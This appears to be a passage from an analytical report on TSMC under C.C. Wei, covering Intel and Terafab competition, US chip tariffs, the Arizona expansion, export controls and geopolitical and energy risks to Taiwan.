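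Intel is both a TSMC customer and, in Wei's words, a "formidable" competitor. A customer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced node fully, then another one or two to bring its product to high volume. Wei argues that neither government support nor money can shorten this by much. In July he repeated a customer's remark that changing foundries is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven. The long timeline protects TSMC from a sudden loss of orders, but TSMC will also need years to win back any customer that leaves.

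Intel's more immediate opportunity is in packaging. Its EMIB-T method embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where chips connect, so it doesn't need a connecting layer under the whole package. Chan said in April that this could suit very large designs. Wei welcomed it in July. If Intel packages some of the processors that TSMC cannot, TSMC can sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

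Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether packaging might give Intel a way into the wafer business. Wei said the two businesses were separate, since otherwise ASE, a large packaging company, would also have become a foundry competitor. The comparison is weak because Intel, unlike ASE, has advanced fabs, and a customer that comes to trust Intel's packaging may be more willing to try its wafers. Wei's welcome probably also depends on the shortage. In October he said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

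### Terafab

Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips for Tesla, SpaceX and his other companies, could become either a competitor to TSMC or a partner. When asked about it in April, Wei gave his usual answer of "no shortcuts," but by October he was considering a partnership. On October 15 he said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026). *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) described his statement as the first public acknowledgment of the talks. Wei was flexible about who would own the fab, but TSMC had to operate it.

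A week earlier, Musk had said that his companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC could sublet part of it, according to iNews24's *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (2026). He also planned to modify the chipmaking machines and build his own where they slowed production. People in the industry worry that such close involvement would teach a customer enough to become a competitor. Wei did not give that as his reason, but it would explain why he was flexible on ownership and firm on control.

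Musk probably needs an experienced operator more than TSMC needs another factory, though TSMC could certainly use one. Intel joined the project in April, so he has an alternative, but Intel lacks TSMC's record in volume production. Chen reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026) that supply-chain sources interpreted the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly.

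On November 2, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a report that Musk might let TSMC build and run the fab after all. The account is second-hand, and such a deal would reverse what Musk had said less than four weeks earlier. Even with an agreement, Terafab could add little before 2029, because Wei estimates that a fab takes another one or two years after construction to reach full output.

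## Tariffs, factories abroad and the risk to Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and sells most of them to American companies. The US government wants more of that production in the United States, and since 2025 it has used the threat of tariffs to get it. Wei has responded by pledging larger and larger investments in Arizona, while keeping the newest technology and most new construction in Taiwan.

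### How a chip tariff would reach TSMC

Importers pay tariffs, and TSMC is rarely the importer. A typical accelerator leaves the fab on a wafer, is packaged in Taiwan, and is then built into a server at another company's factory, perhaps in Taiwan or Mexico. Whoever imports the server into the United States owes the duty. A tariff on loose chips alone would miss this accelerator, so a tariff meant to reach it must also cover products that contain chips.

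The duty applies to the full value of the import, and TSMC's work accounts for only a small part of that. A 25% duty on an accelerator imported at $30,000 would be $7,500, probably more than TSMC earned for making and packaging it. TSMC therefore couldn't offset the tariff by cutting its price. The cost would fall on Nvidia, the cloud companies or their users, and would hurt TSMC only if they bought fewer chips or demanded discounts.

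Wei gave shareholders much the same explanation in June 2025, saying that importers pay tariffs and TSMC is an exporter, but that higher prices could reduce demand. In April, he had told analysts that customers had not changed their behavior. According to TSMC's transcript, he listed tariffs among the year's uncertainties on January 15, 2026, about an hour after the first US chip tariff took effect. In his prepared remarks on the next three calls, he mentioned rising component prices and the wider economy, but not tariffs.

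He had good reason to worry less, because demand exceeds supply. If a tariff makes wafers too expensive for one customer, another will buy them. A tariff would do more damage in 2028 or 2029 if the new fabs have allowed supply to catch up with demand by then.

### What US law now says

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In August 2025 President Trump announced a chip tariff of about 100%, with an exemption for companies building factories in the United States. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the order he signed the following January, is much narrower. It sets a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and products containing them, and exempts imports for US data centers, research, startups, repairs, the public sector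 and several other uses.

The covered chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. Because chips for US data centers are exempt, the duty falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries, such as the H200s that Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. The order also rules out "drawback", the usual refund of duty on re-exported goods.

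The tariff has had little effect on American AI companies. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports is now on*, reports that importers paid no meaningful duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. But the exemption may not last. The order required the commerce secretary to report on data-center chips by July 1 so that Trump could reconsider the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that the government had not published that review as of late August.

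The order also describes a second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in US chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that such a tariff is coming and would exempt companies committed to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

Taiwan negotiated its terms for that second phase in advance. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* presents the January 2026 deal as a way to bring chipmaking back to America. While a Taiwanese company is building a US fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duty. After construction, the limit is 1.5 times its new US capacity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Taiwanese firms promised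 to invest at least $250 billion, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit guarantees.

These ratios could protect most of TSMC's sales. If Arizona eventually makes 30 of every 100 advanced wafers, TSMC could import another 45 without duty, leaving 25 to sell in the rest of the world or import at a higher cost. Because its customers do most of the importing, they would need a way to use TSMC's allowance. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the administration planned to let TSMC share it with large American cloud companies.

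The promise has a weak legal footing. International Trade Insights points out that the trade agreement the two sides signed on February 12 doesn't mention Section 232. The preferential treatment appears instead in the US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

That agreement also capped the general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, but those tariffs later lost their legal basis, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). The administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices, and in July put a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026)). It later proposed another Section 301 tariff of up to 15% on Taiwan, with a hearing in January 2027. 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports that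 chips, computers and servers would be exempt. 안 (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, explains that the proposal leaves out chips because Section 232 already covers them. The Section 232 order therefore matters far more to TSMC than the general tariff on Taiwan.

### Arizona, from $12 billion to $265 billion

In 2020, TSMC promised to invest $12 billion in Arizona, and by April 2024 it had raised this to $65 billion. On March 3, 2025, Wei stood beside Trump at the White House and added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. He added another $100 billion on the July 2026 earnings call, bringing the total to $265 billion, more than four times what TSMC plans to spend worldwide in 2026.

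The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the full plan. Most are still far from production.

| Arizona facility | Technology | Latest stated progress |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4, a version of N5 | high-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | building complete, machines going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
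| Third fab | N2 and A16, a later member of the N2 family | under construction in January 2026 |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | applying for permits in January 2026 |
| Fifth and sixth fabs | newer nodes | no date |
| First packaging plant | advanced packaging | applying for permits in January 2026 |
| Second packaging plant | advanced packaging | no date |
| Four or more plants added in July 2026 | N2 and newer, and packaging | no firm schedule |

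TSMC originally planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026, then delayed it to 2027 or 2028, and has since brought it forward again. Wei said in January 2026 that the first fab's yield was almost equal to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. This removed one of the main doubts about Arizona, whether TSMC could repeat its results with a new workforce.

In April 2025 Wei said that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer nodes would eventually be in Arizona. In October he told analysts that he was preparing to bring N2 there sooner because of AI demand, according to AZ Big Media. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked in January 2026 how soon Arizona would reach that share, Wei gave no date, but offered a "hint" that TSMC had just bought a second large piece of land there. He gave no new percentage when he announced the extra $100 billion.

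By October 2026 TSMC was also considering a site outside Arizona. "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation," Wei told reporters, according to ABC News. Most of TSMC's large American customers had asked for more capacity, ABC reported. TSMC had not yet decided whether to build in Texas, where it was also discussing Musk's Terafab.

### Customers or Washington

In January 2026, Wei said that TSMC bases every overseas decision on its customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support." But the Commerce Department presented the July investment as a result of the January trade deal. In April 2025, Trump said he had told TSMC it would pay a tax of up to 100% if it didn't build in the United States.

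Some evidence supports Wei's view. North American companies provide three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and they are short of chips. TSMC has also brought forward the second fab and bought more land, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to satisfy politicians. But customer demand alone doesn't easily explain why so much of the new capacity is in Arizona, where building costs more. In early 2025, Wei told an audience at National Taiwan University that each step of construction in Arizona needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said TSMC had ended up helping to establish 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million.

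The two explanations, political pressure and customer demand, overlap. If a chip made in Arizona avoids a tariff, an American customer has a commercial reason to ask for it. Wei can then truthfully say he is following his customers, even though US policy has changed what they want. Pressure probably explains the size and timing of the announcements, while demand has more influence on how quickly the fabs are built. Wei set no firm schedule for the extra $100 billion, which gave Washington a large figure but left TSMC in control of the spending.

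Wei was less accommodating about Intel. In October 2024, he said that TSMC had no interest in buying another chipmaker's fabs. The next spring, Reuters reported that TSMC had proposed a joint venture to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to run Intel's factories, and The Information reported a preliminary agreement between TSMC and Intel. Wei told analysts on April 17, 2025, that TSMC was "not engaged in any discussion with other companies regarding any joint venture." He also denied that TSMC was discussing licensing or sharing its technology. His denials were in the present tense, so they left open whether earlier talks had taken place.

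The White House announcement caused alarm in Taiwan, and three days later Wei appeared with President Lai Ching-te in Taipei. He said that American demand had driven the decision and that TSMC's plans in Taiwan would not change. Lai said his government had felt no pressure from Washington. TSMC's later building plans support Wei's assurance, but neither man could easily have admitted to pressure while Taiwan was negotiating over tariffs.

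### The cost of building abroad, and Japan and Germany

Wendell Huang said in October 2026 that the new overseas fabs would take nearly 2 percentage points off TSMC's gross margin for the year, according to 张's transcript. That is about $3.5 billion on the revenue TSMC expects for 2026. Huang had previously forecast 2 to 3 points for the early years, and he credited the improvement to lower costs and TSMC's larger overall size. As more American fabs start up, he expects the loss to widen to 3 to 4 points, which on the same revenue would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year.

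TSMC can afford this, since even a loss of 4 percentage points would leave its margin well above the long-term target of 56%. The cost would be harder to bear if demand fell, because small foreign sites spread their fixed costs over fewer wafers. Wei argues that a large cluster in Arizona will lower the cost per wafer.

TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, started production in late 2024 and makes older kinds of chip, including image sensors. Its German fab, under construction in Dresden, will serve carmakers and industrial companies. In January 2026 Wei said customers' needs would determine the technology in the second Japanese fab. By April he had chosen N3 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), which gives AI customers a third place to get N3 wafers, after Taiwan and Arizona.

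### Export controls

The United States also restricts who TSMC can supply. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made processor in an accelerator from Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules bar TSMC from supplying. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the processor. The US government then told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced AI chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more from a US investigation into the matter.

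TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that a foundry has limited information about who ends up using its chips. This is true when a customer hides the real buyer. But TSMC now inspects the data centers of its customers' customers, so it can learn a good deal about where its chips go when it has a commercial reason to look.

When the United States tightened its rules in January 2025, Wei said his first impression was that the effect would be manageable. TSMC's growth since then suggests he was right about the effect on its business, because American demand has more than replaced any lost Chinese orders.

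### Conflict, earthquakes and electricity

On the day he became chairman in June 2024, Wei said TSMC had discussed with customers whether to move fabs out of Taiwan because of tensions with China. He called this impossible, since 80 to 90% of the company's capacity was on the island. The cost alone supports his view, as TSMC spent $167 billion on factories and equipment in the five years to 2025, mostly in Taiwan. Replacement fabs would also need engineers, suppliers and many years of construction.

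TSMC also has a technical reason to start each new node in Taiwan. Wei said in April 2026 that the newest node needs close contact with the research teams, so TSMC gives it priority for land there. Taiwan's government also wants new nodes to start at home, and officials have described rules that would keep foreign fabs one or two generations behind.

For several years, TSMC's Arizona fabs will offer only partial protection against a disruption in Taiwan. They will start making N3 wafers almost five years after Taiwan did, and nearly two years after N2 entered volume production there. Until the third Arizona fab opens, a war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off the supply of N2 chips. Wei has said little about how TSMC would respond. Mark Liu, his predecessor as chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact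 with foreign suppliers.

A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, stores at most about two weeks' worth of natural gas, and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. When Laura Chen of Citigroup asked in January 2026 about power for the world's data centers, Wei replied, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first," and said he needed enough of it to expand without limits.

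Trouble in the Middle East tested this supply within months. Huang told analysts on April 16 that Taiwan's government had secured liquefied natural gas "through at least May" and was looking for more. He expected no near-term disruption, but the assurance covered only about six weeks. TSMC also held safety stocks of specialty chemicals and gases such as helium, and bought them from several regions. In the trade deal, Taiwan agreed to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and crude oil. These purchases would help if Middle Eastern supplies failed, but would do little against a blockade, because American shipments also have to reach Taiwan's ports.

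Earthquakes have cost TSMC much less so far. The company put its losses at about NT$3 billion after the large earthquake of April 2024 and NT$5.3 billion after another in January 2025. The second figure was about 0.14% of that year's revenue. TSMC designs its buildings for earthquakes and restarted most of its machines quickly both times. These losses don't indicate how much damage a stronger earthquake directly beneath one of its main sites would do.

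### Too much in Taiwan, or too little

In October 2026 Wei said TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. About 70% of the new sites would be in Taiwan, though the share of capacity may differ because buildings vary in size and some do only packaging. The count suggests that much of the 12-plant Arizona plan will come later, because the five or six foreign sites have to include any work in Japan and Germany.

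Some people in Taiwan fear that TSMC is moving too much abroad. They see the company as a "silicon shield", believing that China would hesitate to attack factories it needs and that the United States would defend an island it can't do without. After the March 2025 announcement, opposition politicians accused Lai's government of giving TSMC away. Wei replies that the research, the newest nodes and most of the construction remain in Taiwan. The Stimson Center doesn't consider American efforts to bring some chipmaking home misguided, but it warns that talk of seizing the industry and then abandoning Taiwan makes people there trust the United States less.

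The opposite criticism is that the world still depends far too much on Taiwan. TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, according to ABC News, and the US proclamation says that America fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Lutnick suggested in 2025 that the United States and Taiwan each make half of America's chips. In January 2026 he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain, which Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

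The second criticism has more evidence behind it for the rest of this decade. If a shield exists, a few fabs in Arizona won't remove it while every new node starts in Taiwan. Packaging also depends on Taiwan. Nvidia began making Blackwell processors in Arizona in 2025, but the wafers still had to be shipped to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, and in January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona.
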